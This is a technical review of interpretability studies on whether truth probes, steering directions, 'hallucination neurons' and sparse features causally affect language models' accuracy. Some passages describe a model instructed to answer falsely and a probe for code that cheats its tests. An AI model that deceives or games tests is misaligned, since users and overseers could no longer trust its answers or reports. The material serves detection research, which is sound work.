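Tiwari and colleagues recorded which way the answers changed. Their probe comes from Bürger and colleagues (2024). To fit it, they regressed activations on two labels at once (whether the statement is true and whether it contains "not") and kept only the direction for truth. They avoided logistic regression because its most heavily weighted features depend on the penalty. Strengthening the penalty left training accuracy at 0.98 or above but changed almost all of the top 30 features.

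They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly, then asked for "True" or "False" on statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, half of the sets negated. Under this instruction the probe still separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features approximates the activation there as $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The probe's score then splits into one term per feature:

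$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Of the two feature rankings mentioned earlier, one uses $|w \cdot d_i|$, the alignment with the probe. The other uses the gradient of $M$, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False":

$$A_i = \mathrm{average}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

The lists overlapped by about 12 per cent whether they contained 16 features or 200, and the rank correlation across all features was only 0.10.

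Tiwari and colleagues ablated a set of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each one. For features high in both rankings, the flip rate rose from 13 per cent with 16 removed to 27 per cent with 54, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only features and 1 per cent for random ones. It peaked at 31 per cent with 96 removed, then fell to 10 per cent with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the verdict the other way. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

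A comparison of sets of 16 features, averaged over five samples of statements, separates the effect on the model from the effect on the probe:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest by alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
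| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9 per cent of its length, against 5.7), so the shared features didn't flip more answers because more of the activation was removed. The gradient ranking did no better than alignment when used alone, probably in part because it also doesn't account for how active a feature is. Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so that direction does affect the verdict, but alignment with the probe's weights was a poor way to find the features responsible.

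On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, which implies that about 74 flips made a correct answer wrong and only 16 corrected a wrong one. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the lower accuracy means it followed that instruction slightly more often. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features control the output without restoring honesty, but the flips show more exactly that the features support the answer "True".

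The ratio of 86 to 4 overstates the asymmetry, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, leaving only 90 answers that could move towards "True". The ablation flipped 12 per cent of the "True" answers and 4 per cent of the "False" ones. The method also favours flips to "False", because removing a feature that supports "True" can only reduce support for that answer. Amplifying the same features would show whether they can turn "False" into "True" equally well. Neither point makes honesty a better explanation, since a feature that restored honest answers should have raised accuracy.

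This evidence comes from one model and one layer, and the effect varied by topic. In a balanced sample, the same kind of ablation flipped 24 per cent of answers about Spanish translations and none about classes of animals. The method also depends on the autoencoder preserving the signal that the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a Qwen3-8B probe for code that cheats its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal. Ablating the aligned features then changed the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but changed hardly any on the real ones.

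### Many directions can flip the same answer

If a truth direction affects the verdict, it needn't be the only one that does. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of perpendicular directions that all flip a model's answers to simple factual statements. A cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of such directions:

$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

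They trained the directions with three objectives. Adding a direction should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, projecting it out should make the model answer "No" to a true one, and the model's replies to unrelated instructions should stay the same. During training, "Yes" and "No" were the only possible outputs. To test a whole cone, they drew 64 random directions from inside it. The table gives the average share of correctly answered statements whose answers became wrong:

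| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, nearly any direction inside a five-dimensional cone flipped nearly every answer, so flipping answers does not show that a direction is the only truth direction.

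Yu and colleagues go further and argue that the model represents truth along several axes, of which the difference of means captures one. They support this with the cosines between the difference of means and the axes of each cone, which in Gemma-2-9B were between 0.12 and 0.23 for the first axis and around $10^{-9}$ for the rest. Two random directions in that model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.017. A value ten million times smaller suggests that the training procedure made the later axes perpendicular to the difference of means. The finding that these axes flip answers still stands, but their angle to the difference of means is not evidence of how the model represents truth.

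The larger doubt, which Wang and Veitch's trained edits also raised about attention heads, is that an optimiser rewarded for flipping answers can find directions that do so through routes the model doesn't normally use. A useful control would train cones to flip answers to yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with facts. If the same directions worked there, they would control agreement rather than truth. One observation suggests that they may control agreement. When Yu and colleagues allowed any output, steered models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions affect something more general than two English words, which could be either assent or truth. However, the same procedure failed to find a meaningful cone for the sentiment of film reviews, so training doesn't produce a working cone for just any concept.

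Ablating the directions left the model's other behaviour mostly unchanged. On 200 unrelated instructions, the average divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the ablation was at most 0.045, where 0 means no change. But the directions were trained to keep this divergence low, and Yu and colleagues discarded any for which it exceeded 0.1.

### Steering the next word

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests steering without asking the model for a verdict such as "Yes" or "True", so a direction that only encourages agreement should have no advantage. The test cuts off a statement just before the part that makes it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifts the activation at the last token by $+\alpha\theta$ or $-\alpha\theta$. It then measures the change in log probability of the correct ending ("Latvia") and of random tokens of the same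 length.

The measure is a difference in differences. With $\Delta$ as the change in log probability, $c$ for the correct ending, $r$ for the random one and the sign for the direction of the push,

$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^+ - \Delta_c^-) - (\Delta_r^+ - \Delta_r^-)$$

Suppose a positive push raises the correct ending by 0.5 and the random one by 0.3, while a negative push lowers them by 0.4 and 0.3. The difference between the two pushes is then 0.9 for the correct ending and 0.6 for the random one, so $\beta_3$ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Subtracting the random ending's difference removes any shift that affects all tokens equally. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that shift as success.

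The test covered 16 models and three subjects (cities, medicines and word definitions), or 48 combinations. To make effects comparable, the study divided $\beta_3$ by the residual standard deviation and took the absolute value. These are the results for the larger of two pushes, three standard deviations of each probe's scores:

| Direction | Average normalised effect | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|
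| Difference of means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine, last token | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues' truth probe | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL, trained on all tokens | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. sAwMIL, the study's own variant, also learns which tokens in a statement carry the truth signal. sAwMIL's lead over Bürger and colleagues' probe is well within the margin of error. Tiwari and colleagues decomposed that same probe, so it has affected outputs in two quite different tests.

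The difference of means ranked last, whereas Marks and Tegmark usually found it best. The position of the push may explain this. Marks and Tegmark fitted and applied their directions at the end of complete statements. Here, the difference of means was also fitted on the last tokens of complete statements, but the push was applied before the ending, when the statement could not yet be true or false. There is no obvious reason why a direction that represents a finished statement's truth would help the model recall a country's name. The sAwMIL direction, which was learned from every token, may suit this earlier position better. The scaling of the pushes could also have affected the ranking, because the study scored the difference of means along a direction corrected for covariance, so its standard deviations may not match those of the other directions.

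Two features of the test limit what a significant result means. It compares correct endings with random tokens, so a direction that made every country's name more likely after "is in" would also give a positive $\beta_3$. A test that compared "Latvia" with "Estonia" would be harder to pass, and would address the doubt about likelihood that applies to the 2023 results. The summary also uses absolute values, so a direction that consistently made correct endings less likely would score as well as one that made them more likely.

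### A probe that restores no suppressed answers

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared two kinds of direction on answers in ordinary prose. They used Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English, and 25 facts, each contradicted in five ways. When the prompt asserted a falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model erred on one to four of the 25. It erred on 18 when the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, such as by asking for the population of London while calling it the capital of France.

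In 25 of the 29 errors, the right word was still detectable inside the model. Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens, which uses a residual stream vector to score every token in the vocabulary by estimating how changes at that layer affect the final output. They called an answer suppressed if the right token ranked in the top ten in layers 19 to 29 of 32 but the model repeated the falsehood. The lens also gives a direction for any token, and they projected the false token's direction out of those layers while the model rewrote its answer.

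| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed at all |
|---|---|---|
| False token | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| True token | 0 | 12 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| Truth probe | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the results for the false token and the random direction without knowing which intervention had produced each answer. They agreed on 84 per cent of the false-token answers. Removing the false token's direction also made three answers worse.

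The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about other facts, and it predicted whether a prompt's premise was true with up to 77 per cent accuracy. Davide and Collovà conclude that decoding a falsehood and controlling it are separate abilities. Their results fit that conclusion, but the comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage. The probe reached 77 per cent at layer 10, but only about 61 per cent in the layers where they ablated its direction. Removing the direction also seems the wrong intervention. If the direction carries the information that a premise is false, removing it should make the model less likely to correct the premise. Pushing activations towards "false premise" at layer 10 would have been a better test of the probe.

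The direction that worked is also not a truth direction. It differs for every prompt, and someone has to know which word is false before removing it. The intervention works by suppressing a particular word. In a check on 116 correct answers, removing the true token's direction deleted the right word from 99 of them, sometimes leaving "Italian painter" where the artist's name should be. In 11 of the cases where the intervention suppressed a false word, the model then produced the right one. This is good evidence that the right answer was available, but the method offers no general way to make the model truthful.

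### Verdicts, free answers and accuracy

Steering along a truth direction can change whether the model answers "True" or "False" without making its answers more accurate. Let $z$ be the logit of "True" minus that of "False", so the model answers "True" when $z > 0$. If steering adds about the same amount $b$ to $z$ on every statement, the cut-off on the original $z$ moves from $0$ to $-b$. The order of the statements by $z$ stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

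If a model judges 80 of 100 true statements and 80 of 100 false ones correctly, a push towards "True" might correct 15 of the 20 mistakes on true statements and spoil 30 correct verdicts on false ones. This would change 45 verdicts but lower accuracy from 80 to 72.5 per cent. A push that affects every statement equally can raise accuracy only if the model was already biased towards one answer. Any further improvement requires the effect to depend on the statement. This is possible because later layers are nonlinear, but a flip rate can't show whether it happens.

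In the verdict experiments of Marks and Tegmark and of Yu and colleagues, an intervention succeeded if it made the model accept false statements and reject true ones. This is a fair way to show that a direction affects the model's verdict, but the experiments didn't test whether the same direction could correct a mistake.

Changing a free-form answer takes more than shifting one logit, because the model has to continue coherently from what it has already written. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B along directions associated with admitting ignorance. Most of its made-up answers then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations worked equally well. Steering the opposite way turned refusals mostly into made-up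 answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that these directions control how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it.

Improvements in accuracy are even rarer. Davide and Collovà corrected 11 of 25 wrong answers by removing a false word's direction, but they didn't test whether this harms answers that are already right. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on short factual questions along truth directions specific to one kind of task. This made the model more confident in answers it already knew rather than correcting its wrong ones. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports a similar result for sparse features chosen because they predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Changing these features shifted the model's preferences between answers but gave no general advantage in correcting errors.

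## Do neurons and sparse features that predict wrong answers cause them?

Researchers have also looked for single neurons and sparse features, which are smaller than attention heads, that are more active when a model answers wrongly. If these components cause the errors, suppressing them should reduce errors, and suppressing random components of the same kind should not. Few experiments have made exactly this comparison.

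### Finding hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. They asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that held the answer itself rather than filler such as "The answer is".

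To measure how much each neuron contributes, they used a ratio called CETT. If neuron $j$ adds the vector $h^{(j)}$ to the output $h$ of its MLP, then

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

For example, if the MLP's output is (3, 4), which has length 5, a neuron that contributes (0, 1) has a CETT of 0.2. A neuron that contributes (0, −1), in the opposite direction, has the same CETT. CETT measures the size of a neuron's contribution to one layer, not its effect on the answer, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of "causal efficacy". Ranking neurons by how well their CETT predicts errors is therefore still correlational.

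Gao and colleagues averaged the CETT values for each response separately over the answer tokens and over the other tokens. They labeled the answer tokens of wrong responses 1 and everything else 0, so that the classifier would not pick neurons that are active on answers whether right or wrong. (One formula in the paper reverses these labels, evidently by mistake.) They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and kept the neurons with positive weights. These were between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons, or about nine of the 459,000 in Llama-3.1-8B.

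They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's held-out accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that can be suppressed without lowering the TriviaQA score, so the selection isn't purely correlational. A good TriviaQA score under suppression would therefore not be independent evidence about the neurons.

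The table gives the classifier's accuracy and, in brackets, the accuracy for the same number of random neurons. The test sets were balanced, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
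| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The last column comes from questions about invented entities, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist. Any confident answer is false, so the classifier presumably only had to distinguish answers from refusals, which may explain why some of the scores are so high. Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons beat random ones in every model and setting, but for Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, the selected neurons did worse than both random neurons and guessing.

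The same classifiers worked on the base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons originate in pretraining. The result shows that the predictive signal is present before instruction tuning, but it does not show that the signal causes errors.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To test for causes, Gao and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 and measured four kinds of compliance: answering a question with a false premise, adopting false claims from a supplied text, dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it, and following harmful instructions. They did not measure how often the model answered ordinary factual questions wrongly under this scaling.

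Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$, by about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, but not always steadily. As $\alpha$ increased, Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to doubtful users more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues argue from these results that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model might invent an answer because someone has asked for one.

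The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly because Gao and colleagues describe no control with random neurons. Tripling the activations of arbitrary neurons might also weaken refusals or make a model easier to talk out of its answers. One of the four benchmarks is also an odd measure of error because it counts following the supplied text as compliance, and users often want a model to follow the text they supply.

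A direct test would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals on factual questions at each value of $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues don't report one, and they acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

### The replication and its five checks

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-3-4B and on MedGemma-4B, a medical version of it. The L1 classifier kept two to nine of each model's 348,160 neurons. Detection still worked, though unevenly. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.97 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on Natural Questions.

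Cavus and colleagues say that some of these results exceed the original ones, but the replication reports how far AUROC exceeds 0.5, while the original reports how far accuracy exceeds that of random neurons. The replication also counted refusals, which the original had excluded, as wrong answers, so its classifier may partly detect refusals.

They then proposed five checks for any claim that a behaviour is localised in a few neurons. Three of them concern the selection itself:

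| Check, on Gemma-3-4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Also ranked at the top with an L2 (ridge) penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close match among the neurons left out. Searching for the best match among 348,000 neurons will always turn up some correlation, but with 500 examples the best of that many unrelated neurons would reach only about 0.2. The overlap in the third row is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share six or seven neurons, so resampling the same data replaces about a third of the set. One would expect this when an L1 penalty selects among near-copies.

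The sets of neurons selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, far more than chance would produce, while the sets selected on BioASQ and Natural Questions had none. Yet the classifier trained on Natural Questions detected errors on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.81, so different neurons evidently carry much of the same information.

Cavus and colleagues go too far when they infer that the selected neurons are "not uniquely necessary". A correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share about half of their variance. Even neurons that are always active together can write different vectors to the residual stream, so a neuron that can replace another in the classifier may not be able to replace it in the model.

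### Suppressing them made answers slightly worse

The remaining check was an intervention with random neurons from the same layers as a control. These are the shares of questions that the models answered correctly, on 500 questions with five random seeds:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma-4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
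| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppression had a significant causal effect that random neurons did not reproduce, but their significance tests ($p < 0.001$ for Gemma and $p = 0.026$ for MedGemma) compare suppression with no intervention, not with suppression of random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and suppressing the selected ones lowered it by 2.4, a difference of one point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, the random neurons moved accuracy by 1.8 points in the other direction, twice as far as the selected ones did. An effect of one or two points could therefore easily depend on which neurons one happens to pick.

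The effect also has the wrong sign. If the neurons caused wrong answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy.

This isn't a fair test of the original hypothesis, though, because the scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer. If suppression made the model less compliant, so that it replaced 50 invented answers with "I don't know", its accuracy would stay the same. If the model also began refusing questions it had been answering correctly, its accuracy would fall. The replication also selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, not only those with positive weights, so some of the neurons it suppressed may have been more active on correct answers. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the interventions damaged the models' general abilities.

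### Medical errors that random neurons detect as well

The control with random neurons is more informative in *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). It tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 21,000 questions each, drawn from four medical datasets. At each model's best layer, Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons by how well each alone separated right from wrong answers. They then compared probes on the top $k$ neurons with probes on $k$ random ones.

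The selected neurons did better than random neurons only in small sets, mainly those with fewer than about 50 neurons. In sets of about 300, random neurons did about as well. An L1 penalty kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons in a single layer, compared with about nine in all of Llama-3.1-8B in the original study.

One likely reason for this difference is the scale of the inputs. Dividing an activation by 100 means its weight must be 100 times as large to have the same effect, which also multiplies the L1 penalty on that weight by 100. CETT values are small fractions, so the penalty on their weights is severe, whereas Vankadaru and colleagues rescaled activations to a standard deviation of 1 for their main probes. Because the number of neurons an L1 classifier keeps depends on this scaling, it is a poor measure of how many neurons in the model carry the signal.

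The next table gives the AUROC of each detector. The last column is calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers. It shows how well a detector would do if it ranked questions using only the error rate of whichever of the four datasets each question came from.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
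| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron got 74 per cent of the medical exam questions in MedQA wrong, but only 5 per cent of the automatically generated questions in PubMedQA. Most of its detector's success could therefore come from recognising the type of question. When trained and tested on MedQA alone, the detector had an AUROC of only 0.58. Any 500 neurons are probably enough to distinguish exam questions from questions about research abstracts. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the success of random neurons is therefore weak evidence that an error signal is spread through the layer. The evidence is much better for Llama-3.1, whose detector reached 0.79 within MedQA.

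Vankadaru and colleagues steered the models at the layer where detection worked best, using the neurons with the highest CETT, the principal component with the greatest variance, or the difference of means. They tested the effects on held-out questions. Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95 per cent interval for the difference: −0.0002 to 0.0096). After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In some combinations, the models gave fewer than 50 wrong answers to the test questions, too few to detect a modest effect.

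Vankadaru and colleagues argue that their interventions were not too weak, because the share of correct answers stayed flat as they increased the strength. But the share would also stay flat if every strength they tried were too weak, and they report no positive control. Their results rule out a large advantage for the selected neurons at those strengths, but they don't rule out a causal role, since the experiments changed only one layer and the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

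### Neurons for false citations

Suppression has had more encouraging results with made-up references. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on computer science topics and checked five fields of each reference separately: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Probes trained on errors in one field performed close to chance on the others, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59, so Chen and colleagues selected a different set of neurons for each field.

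Their selection method avoids some problems of a plain L1 penalty. They computed CETT values for all 1.77 million neurons and fitted an elastic net, which adds a small ridge penalty to the L1 penalty so that correlated neurons can share the weight. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that had positive weights in more than 60 per cent of the fits. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold. This is good evidence that the neurons' association with errors isn't due to chance, though an association produced by a confound would also pass this test.

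The intervention covered about 100 references per condition. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in each field when Chen and colleagues changed that field's own neurons:

| Field (neurons) | No change | Own neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | Own neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title (224) | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors (78) | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year (129) | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
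| Venue (51) | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI (30) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that suppression improves performance across fields, but when they suppressed a field's own neurons, only titles and authors improved noticeably. DOIs barely changed, and years and venues got worse. The two gains were six or seven references each, about one standard error if the references are independent.

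Suppressing the selected neurons looked better than suppressing random ones in four of the five fields ($p = 0.062$). Much of that advantage arose because random suppression reduced accuracy, especially for titles, where it fell by 16 points. That drop is surprisingly large for a change to at most 0.013 per cent of the model's neurons. Chen and colleagues averaged over five random trials, and the individual results would show whether one trial was responsible. They also report only one row of random results, although the selected sets range from 30 to 224 neurons.

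Amplification had more consistent effects. Doubling a field's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 2 to 8 points in all five fields, and quadrupling them lowered it further. But the study describes no control that amplified random neurons, and some of the effect looks like general damage, because quadrupling the title neurons also cut the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4 per cent, although the output remained well-formed.

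The effects were also not specific to the intended fields. Suppressing the year neurons raised accuracy in every field except the year. These neurons may well contribute to false citations, but the evidence doesn't show that each set controls errors in its own field. A test with a larger sample and random sets of neurons matched in size would be fairly easy to run, and might settle whether the gains for titles and authors are real.

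Chen and colleagues also cite the original hallucination-neuron study as having reduced errors on factual questions. As explained above, that study measured compliance instead.

### Sparse features that correlate with success

Another approach looks for features that accompany correct answers and amplifies them. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which together cover nearly every layer. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its activation while the model generates an answer and whether the answer was correct. They took the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. Its steering strength $c_i$ is its average activation on correct answers, and from the last token of the prompt onwards the method adds

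$$x' = x + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the sum covers the selected features in that layer. The whole procedure took about nine minutes on one graphics card for 4,000 examples, and it needs no gradients.

Cho and colleagues describe correlation as a way of finding candidates and intervention as the causal test. Only one version of the method, CorrSteer-P, includes that test for individual features. It steers with each feature alone and keeps those that raise accuracy on validation data. CorrSteer-A keeps the top feature from every layer without checking any of them. For Gemma-2 2B, the average scores over several random seeds were:

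| Benchmark | Unsteered | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, 4 options) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge, 10 options) | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |

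The check helped on bias and largely prevented the damage to mathematics performance, but it didn't improve the MMLU score. It is also lenient, because any rise in validation accuracy counts, so a feature whose effect was pure noise could pass nearly half the time.

The largest gains were in refusing harmful requests and avoiding biased answers, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge. Steering made almost no difference on SimpleQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the method amplifies existing behaviours and does not add knowledge.

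Most of the 3.3-point gain on MMLU, the apparent exception, may come from formatting. Gemma-2 2B often responds with something other than A, B, C or D, which counts as wrong. When Cho and colleagues restricted the unsteered model to the four letters, it scored 55.4 per cent, almost the same as the steered model's average of 55.5. They point out that steering reached 56.3 with one of the five random seeds, but the average is the fairer comparison. Similarly, steering raised the MMLU-Pro score from 14.0 to 17.6 per cent when the output was unrestricted, but by only half a point when it was restricted to the ten options.

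Cho and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by removing every feature whose automatic description mentioned punctuation, code or other formatting. Steering with the remaining features, whose descriptions mentioned topics such as medicine or mathematics, still gave 55.1 per cent on MMLU. But a feature with a medical description can also make answer letters more likely, and 55.1 per cent is still slightly below the score with the restriction and no steering.

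The controls with random features don't settle the question either. Steering with one random feature per layer cut MMLU accuracy to 6.3 per cent, or to 28.7 per cent when the output was restricted to the four answer letters, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The choice of features therefore matters, but outperforming a model this badly damaged doesn't show that the selected features improve the model's knowledge.

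### Why another study found no gain

In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) found almost no effect from such features. They trained their own sparse autoencoders and selected 300 features, partly by correlation with correctness. Ablating these one at a time changed calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 128 features that had seemed most helpful lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised calibration error by 0.14 points. DeepSeek-7B-Chat scored 51.0 per cent on their MMLU questions both with CorrSteer and without steering.

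Single features may have small effects because other features carry the same information. The failure of groups of features is stronger evidence against a causal role, but the features in these groups were chosen by their individual effects, which were close to zero and therefore noisy.

Miao and colleagues contrast these results with their own method, CORAL, which raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 50.8 to 54.0 per cent on MMLU and from 55.7 to 73.1 on RACE, a reading comprehension test. They call it steering, but it doesn't change the model's activations. A small neural network reads the residual stream for each answer option and predicts the error in the probability $p_j$ that the model gives to that option. CORAL then corrects the probabilities directly:

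$$p'_j \propto \max(p_j + \gamma \tilde{r}_j,\ 0)$$

where $\tilde{r}_j$ is the predicted correction, shifted so that the corrections for one question sum to zero, and $\gamma$ is a strength. The gains show that the activations contain information about the right option that the model's own probabilities don't fully reflect. They say nothing about whether changing those activations would make the model choose better, because CORAL bypasses the rest of the model.

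CorrSteer's gain on Gemma and its failure on DeepSeek are compatible. Miao and colleagues score a model by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so it cannot lose points by producing anything other than a listed option. They also put worked examples in the prompt, whereas Cho and colleagues gave none for MMLU. If CorrSteer mainly helps a model answer in the right format, it should raise Gemma's score in free generation and leave DeepSeek's unchanged. Cho and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation, since steering raised its MMLU accuracy only from 61.4 to 61.7 per cent. A gain that small would be hard to detect with the 2,800 questions that Miao and colleagues used.

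Formatting may not be the whole explanation, because the models and autoencoders also differ and Miao and colleagues give few details of how they ran CorrSteer. Running CorrSteer on both models, once with free generation and once with option probabilities, would separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the model.

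## What do the chosen components track when they do not track truth?

A component can predict correct answers because it tracks a confound, such as the length or topic of the answer. More data of the same kind won't expose the problem, because a component that tracks only the confound would predict the new answers just as well. To detect it, researchers have to find or construct cases in which the confound doesn't predict whether an answer is true.

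### Answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well the length of an answer predicts that it is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets after seeing five worked examples, and another language model judged the answers. The study compared length with several published detectors, two of which use activations. Eigenscore measures how much activations vary across several sampled answers, and eRank measures roughly how many dimensions an answer's activations occupy. Among the other detectors, perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens are under the model, and semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning.

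| Score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | | |
| Length of the answer itself | 0.671 | 0.693 | | |

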